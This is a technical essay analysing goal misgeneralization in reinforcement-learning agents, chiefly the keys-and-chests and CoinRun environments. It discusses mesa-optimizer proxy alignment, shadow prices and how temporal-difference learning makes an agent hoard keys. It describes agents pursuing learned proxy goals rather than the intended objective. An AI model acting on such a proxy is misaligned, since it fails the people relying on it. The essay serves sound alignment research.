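The same work describes a case without reinforcement learning. The researchers showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model evaluates an arithmetic expression with two unknowns and asks the user for the value of each. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, it still asked a redundant question, such as what the value of 6 was, before answering. Asking a question helps to produce the right answer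 when a value is missing, and a value was missing in every example.

How the designer reverses the ratio of keys to chests also matters. Suppose the number of chests stays at 6 and the number of keys rises from 3 to 12. The relation between keys and reward stays the same, with each key adding one chest to the reward up to the sixth and later keys adding nothing. Pearl and Bareinboim similarly show that effects carry over between populations that differ only in how readily people take the treatment. The agent has only been on the rising part of the curve, and its mistake is to extrapolate from there. If instead the number of keys stays at 6 and the number of chests falls from 12 to 3, the curve itself changes, and the fourth key, which was worth a chest in training, is worth nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues change both numbers, so their test combines the two cases.

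Manheim and Garrabrant drew a related distinction in a taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the taxonomy. In the causal variety, the relationship between proxy and goal is not causal, so changing one may fail to affect the other. In the extremal variety, the relationship changes when somebody pushes the proxy to an extreme. CoinRun resembles the causal variety, while keys and chests resembles the extremal one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that the extremal variety is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply and often with little warning. The value of a key does drop abruptly, from one chest to none. The parallel is loose, however, because nobody chose keys as a target, and Goodhart's law is usually about a measure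 that somebody chose for that purpose.

Pearl and Bareinboim's second example fits the end wall better. Suppose the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Skills improve with age but have no influence on how people respond to the treatment. The effect at a given skill level is then an average over the ages of the people at that level. If New Yorkers acquire their skills earlier, the figures from Los Angeles will be wrong for New Yorkers with exactly the same skills. In CoinRun, the wall corresponds to language skills and the coin's position $c$ to age:

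$$P^*(\text{reward} \mid do(\text{go to wall}), \text{wall}) = \sum_c P(\text{reward} \mid do(\text{go to wall}), c)\, P^*(c \mid \text{wall}).$$

In training, the coin is always beside the wall, so going to the wall always works, but in the test the coin can be anywhere. The CoinRun agent has learned to use the wall as a stand-in for the coin. Keys, by contrast, really do help produce reward, but the key collector pays too little attention to whether there are chests for them to open.

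### Whether the generator is a confounder

The generator sets the number of keys and chests, so it influences both how many keys the agent collects and how many chests it opens. Statisticians call something that influences both a supposed cause and its outcome a confounder. A confounder can produce a correlation where there is no effect, or make a real effect look larger. One might therefore suspect that keys tracked reward through the generator, as the wall did.

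If every training level has 3 keys and 10 chests, the ratio can't produce a correlation across levels, because it never varies. Suppose instead that the levels vary in size, so that half have 3 keys and 6 chests and the rest have 6 keys and 12 chests. The agent then earns more in the levels with more keys, which also have more chests. But the extra chests don't increase the reward by themselves. The agent would open three chests in a level with 3 keys and 12 chests, and six in a level with 6 keys and 6 chests.

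The layout is a more plausible confounder. In an open maze the agent can reach more keys and more chests, so part of the correlation across levels may come from how open the maze is. Putting a key into the inventory by hand removes that part, because the level generator then no longer determines the number of keys collected. The added key still opens a chest if there are chests to spare.

The ratio determines how large the effect of a key is. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a variable an effect-modifier, and randomization does not remove it. A flawless experiment on the training levels would show that each key is worth one chest, and this result would still be wrong for levels with surplus keys. Removing confounding would not help the agent, because the estimate was not confounded.

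The objection is right that the generator's settings determine whether the proxy works in both games. Varied training levels are therefore an obvious remedy for both, and in CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels helped a great deal. But the designer has to vary different things in each game. Keys and chests were placed randomly throughout training, and the agent still collected too many keys. Those training levels lacked variety in how many keys and chests they contained.

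### Which kind of proxy alignment this is

Before anyone had built the game, Hubinger and colleagues used causal graphs to classify the ways a model can do well in training while pursuing a different objective. They call a mesa-optimizer's own objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ and the objective that training optimizes $O_{\text{base}}$. Both are nodes in a graph of the task. The model can look aligned in training, they argue, only if a path of arrows leads from some node $X$ to each objective and both objectives increase with $X$. They call the general case proxy alignment and name two special cases.

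In side-effect alignment, $X$ is the mesa-objective itself, and pursuing it has the direct effect of increasing the base objective. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well in training. If it later finds a way to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so and sweep again.

In instrumental alignment, the causation runs the other way, and $X$ is the base objective. The robot's goal is now to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so it cleans the floor. Once it discovers that it can vacuum the soil out of a potted plant, it no longer behaves as intended.

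The keys game is an example of side-effect alignment, because collecting keys (the proxy) leads to opening chests (the base objective). The label can be confusing because Langosco and colleagues list the same game under "instrumental goals". They mean that keys are a means to the intended goal of opening chests, whereas in Hubinger and colleagues' instrumental alignment, the intended goal is a means to the proxy. To produce that in a maze, one would have to change the rules, for instance by putting two keys inside every chest. An agent whose goal was to collect keys would then open chests to get them, but would stop opening them wherever loose keys were easier to find.

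The glossary of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, the web version of the paper, adds to the confusion by describing an instrumentally aligned model as pursuing "the proxy as an instrumental goal of increasing the mesa-objective". The glossary's entry on proxy alignment implies that the proxy is the mesa-objective, which would make the proxy a means to itself. The paper's main text clearly defines an instrumentally aligned model as one that optimizes the base objective in order to increase its mesa-objective.

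The taxonomy is meant for mesa-optimizers, and the key-collecting agent may not be one, so for this agent the labels describe only the goal that its behavior suggests.

Hubinger and colleagues also give an example in which a proxy on the reward path always matches the goal in training. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A model that maximizes button presses then behaves exactly like one that maximizes light. The timing of the reward still shows that it is given for the light, not the button press. Timing provides the same evidence in keys and chests, where the reward always arrives on the step that opens a chest. The agent's experience is therefore enough to refute the idea that the game rewards collecting keys, but that evidence alone does not penalize an agent for acting as if it did, because training selects models by how they behave.

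### Moving right also causes reward

CoinRun is harder to place in the taxonomy. The agent has to be able to increase the node $X$ by its own actions, which rules out the layout. A better candidate is moving right, which leads to both the wall and the coin. But if the agent's goal is moving right, $X$ is the goal itself, and CoinRun becomes a case of side-effect alignment, like keys and chests.

The contrast between the two games faces a serious objection. In a CoinRun training level, an agent that stands still does not get the coin. Moving right causes the agent to touch the coin, which causes the reward. The total effect of moving right on reward is positive in training and can vanish when the coin is elsewhere, and the direct effect with coin contact held fixed is zero. Keys give the same results. The objection also applies beyond CoinRun. Hubinger and colleagues describe a maze in which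 all the doors happen to be red during training and reaching a door earns reward. Walking to red things causes the reward there, even though the paint does not.

So the contrast depends on which variables one puts in the graph. It holds between the wall and the key as objects, but fades when one compares moving right with collecting keys as actions. This is more than a matter of wording, because in Langosco and colleagues' experiments the critic learned touching the wall as its proxy, which fits the common-cause graph, while the actor learned to move right, which lies on a causal path to the coin.

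Whichever variables one chooses, CoinRun and the keys-and-chests environment differ in how the proxy is linked to reward. In CoinRun, moving right leads to the coin only because of where the coin is, so a designer can break that link by moving the coin. A key opens a chest because of a rule that holds in every level, so taking chests away makes only the surplus keys useless. With 10 keys and 3 chests, even a perfect agent has to fetch three keys, so the key collector has to keep pursuing keys and learn when to stop. When the coin is in the middle of a CoinRun level, a perfect agent has no reason to go to the end, and the CoinRun agent would do well to drop its proxy altogether.

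## When a key is worth collecting

Each opening uses up one key and one chest, so in a level with $K$ keys and $C$ chests, all reachable in time, the agent can open at most $\min(K,C)$ chests and never needs more than $C$ keys.

### Which object is scarce

An agent can open at most three chests whether there are 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. In the first case, a fourth key would let it open a fourth chest, but an eleventh chest would change nothing. In the second, another chest would help, but another key would not. Seven of the ten keys are surplus, though the agent still has to collect three, and any three will do.

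Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed the best possible return for each level, and their calculation shows how the two kinds of level differ. Their program compares every plan that could be best. Each plan specifies three keys in order, three chests in order, and a way of interleaving them so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest. There are five ways to interleave them, from strict alternation to collecting all three keys first. There are 6 ways to order the three scarce objects and 720 ways to choose and order three of the ten plentiful ones, so there are $6 \times 720 \times 5 = 21{,}600$ plans.

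The total is the same for both kinds of level, but the agent faces a different choice in each. With 3 keys and 10 chests, every plan includes all the keys, and the agent only decides which chests to leave closed. With 10 keys and 3 chests, every plan includes all the chests, so the agent decides which keys to leave behind. Training on the first kind gives an agent practice in passing up chests but hardly any in passing up keys.

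This doesn't change in the course of an episode. Suppose a level starts with $K$ keys and $2K$ chests. After the agent has opened $o$ chests, $K-o$ keys remain, counting those in its inventory, and $2K-o$ chests are still closed. The number of chests to spare is then

$$(2K-o)-(K-o)=K,$$

whatever the value of $o$. Each opening removes one object of each kind, so the difference between them stays the same from the first step to the last, and no key is ever surplus.

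An agent could use either of two rules to value another key. Under the first, the key is always worth as much as a chest. Under the second, it is worth that much only while the agent holds fewer keys than there are closed chests. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, the agent never holds more than three keys and at least seven chests stay closed, so the two rules agree at every step. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, they disagree once the agent holds as many keys as there are closed chests, such as three keys before it has opened any chest, or one key with one chest left. The training levels contain no state in which the first rule assigns value to a key the agent can't use.

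Equal numbers of keys and chests would be enough to guarantee this. The extra chests serve Barnett's other purpose, which was to spare the agent the search for a chest. They also leave spares in case walls cut off some chests.

The guarantee covers how many keys the agent needs, but not when it should fetch them, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe pursuing keys as only approximately harmless in levels with 3 keys and 10 chests. Suppose an agent with one key stands one step to the left of a chest. Another key lies 10 steps to the agent's left, with a second chest one step beyond it. If the agent opens the near chest first, it opens the two chests on steps 1 and 13. If it fetches the key first, it opens them on steps 11 and 23. Fetching the key first is a mistake here, even though the agent needs it, but it reduces the return by only 1% at a discount factor of 0.999.

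Walls create another exception, because they may leave a training level with more reachable keys than reachable chests. This should be rare with ten chests on the grid.

### The shadow price of a key

Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its shadow price. *Sensitivity Analysis*, course notes on maximizing profit with limited resources, defines it as the amount by which the best attainable result changes with one additional unit. The resource doesn't have to be for sale. If a workshop has plenty of wood but has run out of hinges, the shadow price of a hinge is the profit on the door it would complete. More wood is worth nothing to the workshop until it gets more hinges. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of lecture notes, gives the general rule that a resource has a shadow price of zero if the best plan leaves some of it unused.

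In the maze, let $x$ be the number of chests opened, and let the agent maximize $x$ subject to $x \le K$ and $x \le C$. Each limit has a shadow price, $\lambda_{\text{key}}$ for keys and $\lambda_{\text{chest}}$ for chests. Neither price is negative, and at the best $x$ they satisfy

$$\lambda_{\text{key}} + \lambda_{\text{chest}} = 1, \qquad \lambda_{\text{key}}(K-x)=0, \qquad \lambda_{\text{chest}}(C-x)=0.$$

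The first equation divides the reward for an opened chest between the key and the chest that the agent used up. The other two express the rule about unused resources. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the agent leaves seven chests closed, so an extra chest is worth 0 and an extra key is worth 1. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an extra chest is worth 1 and an extra key is worth 0. With equal numbers of keys and chests, the equations don't determine the split. Losing a key would then mean opening one fewer chest, while gaining one would add nothing.

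The proxy goal can be described as a value the agent placed on keys that was right when they were scarce and did not change when they became plentiful. Since the agent no longer learns during the test, it could adjust this value only through a rule already in the network, one that lowers the value of a key as the inventory fills up or the chests run out. The network's input contains the information needed for such a rule. In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the network receives separate grids for the walls, the agent, the remaining chests, the remaining keys and the inventory.

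An agent that still valued keys and chests as it did in training would overvalue keys and undervalue chests in the test. Missing one chest hardly mattered in training because there were so many others, but in the test the agent loses a reward for every chest it misses. Undervaluing chests could therefore also produce some of the weak searching for chests described earlier. However, nobody has measured these values inside the network, and the agent could be collecting keys first and then chests out of a fixed habit, without valuing keys at all.

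### What a detour costs

An agent has to take extra steps to fetch a surplus key. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor already holds one key, the only closed chest is 5 steps to its right, and a loose key lies 4 steps to its left. The loose key is surplus because the agent can already open the chest. An agent that pursues the intended goal walks right and opens the chest on step 5.

Now imagine an agent that receives 1 for each key as well as 1 for each chest. If it goes left first, it picks up the key on step 4, turns round, and opens the chest 9 steps later, on step 13. If it goes right first, it opens the chest on step 5 and picks up the key on step 14. Let a reward on step $s$ count as $\gamma^s$. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues use $\gamma^{s-1}$, which would raise all the figures below in the same proportion.) The two plans are then worth

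$$\gamma^4+\gamma^{13} \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma^5+\gamma^{14}.$$

The second sum is $\gamma$ times the first, so this agent prefers to go left at any discount factor below 1. The same calculation with other distances shows that an agent rewarded equally for both objects goes to whichever is nearer.

Under the intended goal, only the chest counts. Going left first delays reaching it by 8 steps, which multiplies the true return by the discount factor to the eighth power. At a discount factor of 0.999, which both published versions of the game use, the return falls from 0.995 to 0.987, a loss of less than 1%. At a discount factor of 0.9, it would fall from 0.590 to 0.254, a loss of more than half.

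The detour becomes worthwhile if there is a second chest directly behind the first, 6 steps to the right of the agent, because the agent then needs the loose key to open both. If it goes left first, it opens the chests on steps 13 and 14. If it goes right first, it opens the near chest on step 5 but has to walk back for the key and doesn't open the second until step 24.

| Corridor | Order | Chests opened on steps | True return, $\gamma = 0.999$ | True return, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
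|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chest | Chest first | 5 | 0.995 | 0.590 |
| One chest | Key first | 13 | 0.987 | 0.254 |
| Two chests | Near chest first | 5 and 24 | 1.971 | 0.670 |
| Two chests | Key first | 13 and 14 | 1.973 | 0.483 |

With a discount factor of 0.999, going left is better when there are two chests but worse when there is only one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this trade-off more generally: a brief detour for more keys can be worthwhile even if it delays the next chest, as long as it lets the agent open later chests sufficiently sooner. When the discount factor is this close to 1, the better order is the one with the smaller sum of opening steps, here 27 rather than 29. At 0.9, the early chest counts for so much more than the late one that the agent should open it first.

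At 0.999, an agent that gets the order wrong loses about 0.002 with two chests and 0.008 with one. An agent that always fetched the key first would therefore lose very little in the levels where that order is wrong.

The corridor also shows that a shadow price can already account for walking. At 0.999, the best return with two chests is 1.973 with the loose key and 0.995 without it, so the key's shadow price is 0.978. The formula $\min(K,C)$ gives 1 because it leaves out walking. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns that people usually define a shadow price as the most one should pay for another unit, but some of that unit's costs may already have been subtracted, and a manager who subtracts them again will decide wrongly. In the maze, the agent has to weigh the walk against a shadow price of 1, but not against 0.978, which already accounts for it.

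For the same reason, an extra key in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests can be slightly valuable. If it lies right beside a remote chest, it may save the agent some steps, though it can't increase the number of chests the agent opens.

### How strong the pull towards keys has to be

The corridor agent received the same reward for a key as for a chest, which may seem too much for a key. Abdel Sadek and colleagues never train an agent on the proxy goal, but they suggest modeling it as a reward of $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, with $\eta$ anywhere between 0 and 1. In the corridor with one chest and a discount factor of 0.999, the agent goes left first if the reward for a key is at least 80% of the reward for a chest.

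That figure assumes that the agent can come back for the key after opening the chest. In their version of the game, opening the last chest ends the episode, so the agent loses any keys it hasn't collected. Going left delays the chest, which lowers its discounted value by $\gamma^5 - \gamma^{13}$, about 0.008, but gains the agent a key it would otherwise never get. A key reward 0.8% as large as the chest's would be enough to justify the detour. At a discount factor of 0.9, it would have to be about half as large.

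In training, this rule doesn't stop an agent that pursues keys from collecting them all. In a level with 3 keys, the agent has collected every key by the time it opens a third chest. With 10 keys and 3 chests, opening the last chest can leave 7 keys behind, so an agent that planned ahead to collect keys would take them all before opening that chest. The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues behaved much like this, though a simple habit of taking keys first would look the same.

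Picking up a surplus key adds no steps if the key lies on the way to a chest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, all the keys may lie along a shortest route through the chests. An agent seeking keys and one seeking chests would then take the same path. Since the agent picks up keys automatically, collecting every key doesn't prove that it made a detour.

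The researchers measure the proxy by the average number of keys in the agent's inventory during the test. They take an average above three as a sign that the agent gives keys too much priority, because it can open at most three chests. The number of chests still closed would be a stricter threshold. An agent that holds two keys when one chest remains has one more than it can use, though it stays under the limit of three. Counting the extra steps it took to get that key would show how much time the agent spent on it.

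### When delay turns into loss

One surplus key delays a chest by only a few steps, but a level with 10 keys and 3 chests has seven surplus keys. If seven surplus keys lie to the left of the corridor agent, 4 steps apart, and the single chest is still 5 steps to its right, an agent rewarded equally for keys and chests reaches the last key on step 28 and opens the chest on step 61. With a discount factor of 0.999, the true return is then 0.941, compared with 0.995 for going straight to the chest. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses almost all of the true return, which falls below 0.002.

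With a discount factor of 0.999, delay alone can't reduce the return much, since a chest opened on step 128 still brings 88% of the reward it would have brought on the first step. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward, so an agent that collects every key and then opens every chest in time would barely qualify, even though its priorities are plainly wrong. Langosco and colleagues remark that collecting all the keys first doesn't increase episode reward and would lower the discounted return, which is consistent with a loss this small.

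A time limit changes this, because the agent gets nothing for a chest it doesn't reach in time. With a limit of 60 steps, the same route past the seven keys leaves the agent one step short of the chest, and its true return falls from 0.941 to 0. If the chest didn't end the episode, a planner that knew the limit would avoid this even under the proxy goal, because it could open the chest first and still have time to collect all the keys. But the grids that Abdel Sadek and colleagues give their agent don't show how many steps have passed, so the agent can't tell when time is running short and it should turn to the chest.

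The effect of distant keys depends on how much the agent prefers keys to chests. The corridor agent that gets the same reward for both would open the chest before going for a surplus key 20 steps away, so the key would do no harm. An agent that puts every key before every chest would fetch the key first and open the chest 40 steps late. If the key is $a$ steps to the left and the chest is $b$ steps to the right, this second agent opens the chest on step $2a+b$. With $b=5$ and a limit of 128 steps, it would run out of time before opening the chest only if the key were at least 62 steps away. On an empty 13 × 13 grid, no two squares are more than 24 steps apart, so in most mazes of that size it would take several detours to use up the time. The much larger test maze that Barnett proposed would have made running out of time far more likely.

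If keys reappeared, the detours would have no natural end. Under the original rules, the keys run out, and the agent can then pursue any remaining interest in chests without distraction. Suppose a new key appeared on the same square every 5 steps. For the corridor agent that gets 1 for a key and 1 for a chest, walking to the chest and back would take 18 steps. In that time it could collect three keys by staying where it was, while the trip would bring it one chest and the single key waiting on its return. Without a time limit, it would do better never to leave, and the true return would be zero at any discount factor.

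The inventory icons in the original game come close to an endless supply of keys, because an agent drawn to them has no last key to collect before it turns to the chests. When the number of real keys is limited and there is enough time, an agent with some tendency to seek out chests still opens them, and the surplus keys only delay it.

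## How learning turns a means into something pursued for itself

The game gives no reward for picking up a key, so the agent's tendency to pursue keys must come from how it learns. PPO, the method used to train the original agent, adjusts individual moves rather than comparing whole plans. Each adjustment depends on whether the critic's estimate of future reward rose or fell after the move. Because every chest needs a key, that estimate rises when the agent picks up a key.

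### A learning signal without a reward

The change in prospects has a name, the temporal-difference error. If the agent goes from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ and receives the reward $r_t$, the error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate and $\gamma$ the discount factor. It is positive when a step turned out better than the critic expected.

At the start of training, the critic's estimates are uninformative. The agent wanders and happens to cross a key, then later a chest. The reward of 1 on that step is higher than the critic predicted, so the critic raises its estimate for the state just before it, in which the agent had a key and was next to a chest. The next time the agent steps into such a state, the high estimate there produces another positive error, and the critic raises its estimate for the state before that one. Over many episodes,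 the high estimates spread back along the reward path to the moment when the agent picks up the key. Estimates for earlier states stay lower, because an agent without a key may not get one in time.

Suppose that one loose key is left, chests are everywhere, and the half-trained agent manages to fetch the key and use it about 60% of the time. The value of its state is then about 0.6. Once it has the key, it will almost certainly open a chest some ten steps later, which makes the value about $0.999^{10} \approx 0.99$. On the step that picks up the key, the error is

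$$0 + 0.999 \times 0.99 - 0.6 \approx 0.39,$$

although no reward arrived.

The actor learns from these errors. PPO first combines them into an estimate of the move's advantage, which adds up the errors from that step onwards and gives less weight to later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Langosco and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so an error ten steps later still counts for about 59% of its full weight. Some credit for opening a chest therefore reaches the moves that led to the key, even before the critic has learned anything. Once the critic has learned, its estimates credit those moves immediately.

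*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula the actor maximizes, whose main term is the advantage multiplied by the ratio between a move's new probability and its old one. A positive advantage therefore makes a move more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. PPO limits how far the ratio can rise before further increases bring no gain. The limit was 1.2 for the original agent, so a move with a probability of 25% gains nothing by going beyond 30% in one round of updates. If the critic is accurate, the errors of all possible moves average to zero. In the example, if the agent steps onto the key 25% of the time, its other moves must have an average error of about −0.13. Training then makes fetching the key more likely whichever move the agent tries.

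The formula does not distinguish an error caused by a reward from one caused by a rise in the estimate. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) compares this with secondary reinforcement in animals, where something that predicts food comes to act as a reward itself.

Once the critic has learned to expect the reward for opening a chest, opening one produces hardly any prediction error. When the agent has a key and is one step from a chest, the critic's estimate is already close to 1, so receiving the reward barely changes it. At this stage of training, the agent learns almost nothing from opening a chest but a lot from picking up a key, even though the key earns no reward.

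The largest learning signal comes when the agent gets whatever is scarce. When chests are plentiful, an agent with a key will soon reach one whichever way it walks. Heading for a chest 3 steps away instead of one 11 steps away raises the value only from 0.990 to 0.998, a difference about a fiftieth the size of the error at the key. In levels with many keys and few chests, the large jump would come when the agent reaches a chest. The error at the key resembles the key's shadow price, except that it arises inside the learner and depends on how skilled the agent already is. These numbers are invented, and the real agent's errors may have looked different, but keys are still much harder to get than chests in the training levels.

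As the agent gets better at fetching keys, its estimate before the pickup also rises from 0.6 towards 0.99, and the error signal shrinks to zero. The habit remains because an error of zero doesn't reverse earlier learning.

### Why the number of chests drops out

A critic could in principle learn that another key is valuable only while there is a spare chest to open. But a level with 3 keys and 10 chests always has a spare chest, so a critic that only counts the remaining keys makes the same predictions there, discounting aside.

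The critic's training minimizes the squared difference between its estimates and targets computed from the rewards. Learning to check for spare chests would not reduce this error, because the critic's predictions would be the same either way. Checking would also do little to improve the actor's rewards, since fetching another key is nearly always worthwhile in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the general point that if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in some level is also optimal for the intended goal there, then training on that level gives no signal against the proxy.

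Training doesn't discourage the network from counting chests either, and it might learn the right rule by luck. But the agent never practices with only one or two closed chests left, so its behavior then depends on weights fitted to other situations.

The exceptions are training levels in which walls cut off most of the chests. In these levels, the critic would be corrected much more strongly than the actor. Suppose the agent holds one key, can reach only one more chest, and makes an 8-step detour for a surplus key. A critic that counts keys predicts nearly two chests' worth of reward, which is about 1 too much, so it gets a large correction. The detour reduces the agent's reward by only about 0.008. If one level in a hundred is like this, hoarding reduces the actor's reward by less than 0.0001 per level on average. So a critic could learn that surplus keys are worthless while the actor keeps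 collecting them, because doing so barely reduces its reward.

In animals, a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it often enough, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Surplus keys should lose their power in the same way if the agent kept learning where keys are plentiful. The critic's estimate would rise at each pickup and fall again when no extra chest followed. But the agent no longer learns during the test, so surplus keys keep their power.

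### Estimates, moves and goals

The claim that the agent "values keys" can mean that its critic gives high estimates to states in which the agent holds keys, that its actor moves towards keys, or that the network represents having keys as an aim and chooses moves to achieve it. The experiment shows only that the actor moves towards keys.

PPO uses the critic to train the actor, but the trained actor chooses its moves in the test without using it. If the critic overvalues surplus keys during the test, that error can't make the agent pursue them, though similar estimates may have shaped the actor during training.

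The CoinRun agent's critic valued the end wall most, yet the actor always walked on through it. An actor that simply sought what its critic valued would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, so what one part has learned is not a reliable guide to what the other has learned. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values. So in keys and chests, the actor might hoard surplus keys even if the critic estimated their value correctly.

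Langosco and colleagues tested this in only one game. Garcin and colleagues offer a broader reason to expect such differences. They trained PPO agents on Procgen games, first with one network shared by the actor and critic, then with a separate network for each. Compared with the shared network, the separate actor network contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate critic network contained 35% more. Information about the move the agent had just made was 23% higher in the actor's network and 48% lower in the critic's.

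They attribute the disagreement between the actor and the critic to their different jobs. In one of their examples, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line, and an ideal actor could reduce every situation to "accept" or "reject". An actor in the maze could similarly reduce everything to the direction of the next step. The critic has to predict how many more chests the agent will open, and in training the number of keys left determines this. The original key collector's actor and critic shared most of their network, so they could not specialize this freely. But the CoinRun agent had the same design, and its actor and critic still disagreed.

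Evidence for an internal goal would have to come from inside the actor. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a related case, an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignores it and goes to the corner. Yet the agent's network, which has 3.5 million adjustable numbers, contains several channels, or grids of intermediate values, that track where the cheese is. An agent can therefore fail to pursue the intended goal even when its network represents that goal. The paper describes the network as pursuing multiple goals.

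Researchers could look in the key collector's network for channels that track keys and others that track chests. They could then alter a channel by hand so that it indicated a key on an empty square, and see whether the agent went there. If it did, that would show that the network uses a representation of keys to steer. It would not show that the agent wants to *have* keys, since an agent that only approaches key-shaped things would go there too.

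An agent can be attracted to keys even if keys have never led to reward in the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) had a language model control an agent in small grid worlds. When a key opened the door to the goal, the agent fetched it, unlocked the door and reached the goal every time. But goal-like objects with no function also influenced where the agent went. The researchers conjecture that the model had picked up associations in training, such as the one between keys and progress in games, and that the task in the prompt did not fully suppress them. Temporal-difference errors in the grid worlds played no part in this behaviour, so seeing an agent pursue useless objects is little evidence of how it came to do so.

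### Why keys won

The training levels allow an agent to pursue keys but don't force it to. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their theory covers whether goal misgeneralization is possible, not what a network tends to learn. Something else must have led the agent to pursue keys. It was probably not the network's random starting values, because Langosco and colleagues report that the behavior in each of their experiments was consistent across several random seeds.

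They suggest that the proxy in keys and chests is "less sparse" than the intended goal, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. This explanation is weaker than it first seems. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, a perfect agent picks up three keys and opens three chests, so a reward for keys would come exactly as often as the reward for chests. A clumsy agent picks up more keys than it uses, because some episodes end before it reaches a chest, but with so many chests around, the difference should be small. Keys are also rarer than chests on the grid.

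A deeper problem is that density helps an agent that receives the dense reward, and this agent gets no reward for keys. Only the rise in the critic's estimate comes early and often. Density can therefore matter only through the error signal, where the size of the jump at a key seems to matter more than how often it occurs.

A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, argues instead that training favors simple goals. A simple goal requires particular values for fewer of the network's adjustable numbers. In a three-dimensional space, fixing one number leaves a plane and fixing two leaves only a line, and a search that starts at random is more likely to run into the plane. The post's example is the shield collector in Monster Gridworld, which seems to have learned "collect shields and apples" rather than the longer "collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples".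 The two people whose discussion the post summarizes present this explanation as a guess. They proposed to test it by training a few hundred networks and measuring how much room each solution leaves for the numbers to vary, but had no time to do so.

Simplicity alone doesn't easily explain why a network would learn "collect keys". That rule is simpler than "collect keys as long as you hold fewer than there are closed chests", but the network could also have learned "go to the nearest chest if you hold a key, otherwise to the nearest key". This alternative only requires checking the inventory for a key, and it works well whether keys are scarce or plentiful. Nobody has measured how much of a network it or "collect keys" takes up.

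A commenter on the post thought that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more than how simple they are. The post's description of Tree Gridworld fits this. The agent in that game earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best strategy always keeps seven or eight alive. The agent first learns to chop every tree it finds and later learns to chop only when more than six are left, a pattern that seems to be reproducible over 256 runs. It learns the second rule because chopping indiscriminately keeps reducing its reward. Collecting keys indiscriminately loses almost no reward as long as chests are plentiful, so the agent has no reason to learn a similar condition for keys.

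The effects of order and simplicity are hard to separate, since networks often learn simple rules first. The order is also less clear in keys and chests than in Tree Gridworld. The critic has to learn about chests before it can learn about keys, so the earliest large errors come at chests and must reinforce some chest-seeking. But those errors shrink quickly when an agent with a key bumps into a chest anyway, while the errors at keys continue for as long as the agent still fails to get some of them. On this account, keys became the goal because the agent still had something to learn about getting them, while the habit of going from key to chest never got enough practice to become strong.

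This is the most plausible of the explanations, though it is an inference from the algorithm, not a finding. It could be tested by saving copies of the agent throughout training and running each on levels with many keys. If the explanation is right, early copies should pursue keys and chests more evenly, and later ones should hoard more keys. If simplicity explains the hoarding instead, it should appear as soon as a copy can navigate the levels.

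### When rewarding a means earns more

A proxy goal can be a flaw that training failed to remove, but pursuing a means for its own sake can also make an agent better at the real task. Singh and colleagues asked which reward function a designer should give an agent to maximize its fitness, their term for how well it does on that task. They found that the best reward function often isn't fitness itself.

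In one experiment, a simulated bird forages on a 3 × 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird learns a model of the world from experience and plans with it, but it relies only on its current observation, so it doesn't take into account which corridors it has just searched.

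The researchers compared reward functions that combine a reward for eating with a reward for doing something the agent hasn't done recently in the same place. Each result is an average over 200 sampled environments.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

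The bird that received exactly the intended reward ate about one worm in its life. Its model kept predicting food where it had last found some, so it got stuck. The best reward function put most of its weight on exploring, which kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor. Singh and colleagues conclude that rewards of this kind make up for an agent's limitations. An agent with a perfect understanding of its world and enough time to learn would not need them.

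An earlier experiment by Singh and colleagues is closer to keys and chests. An agent gains fitness only by eating, but it can't eat when it is thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Water is like a key because it is useful only for what it makes possible. The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best food-only function also penalized thirst. Fitness depended heavily on the size of the penalty and peaked at 0.04. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

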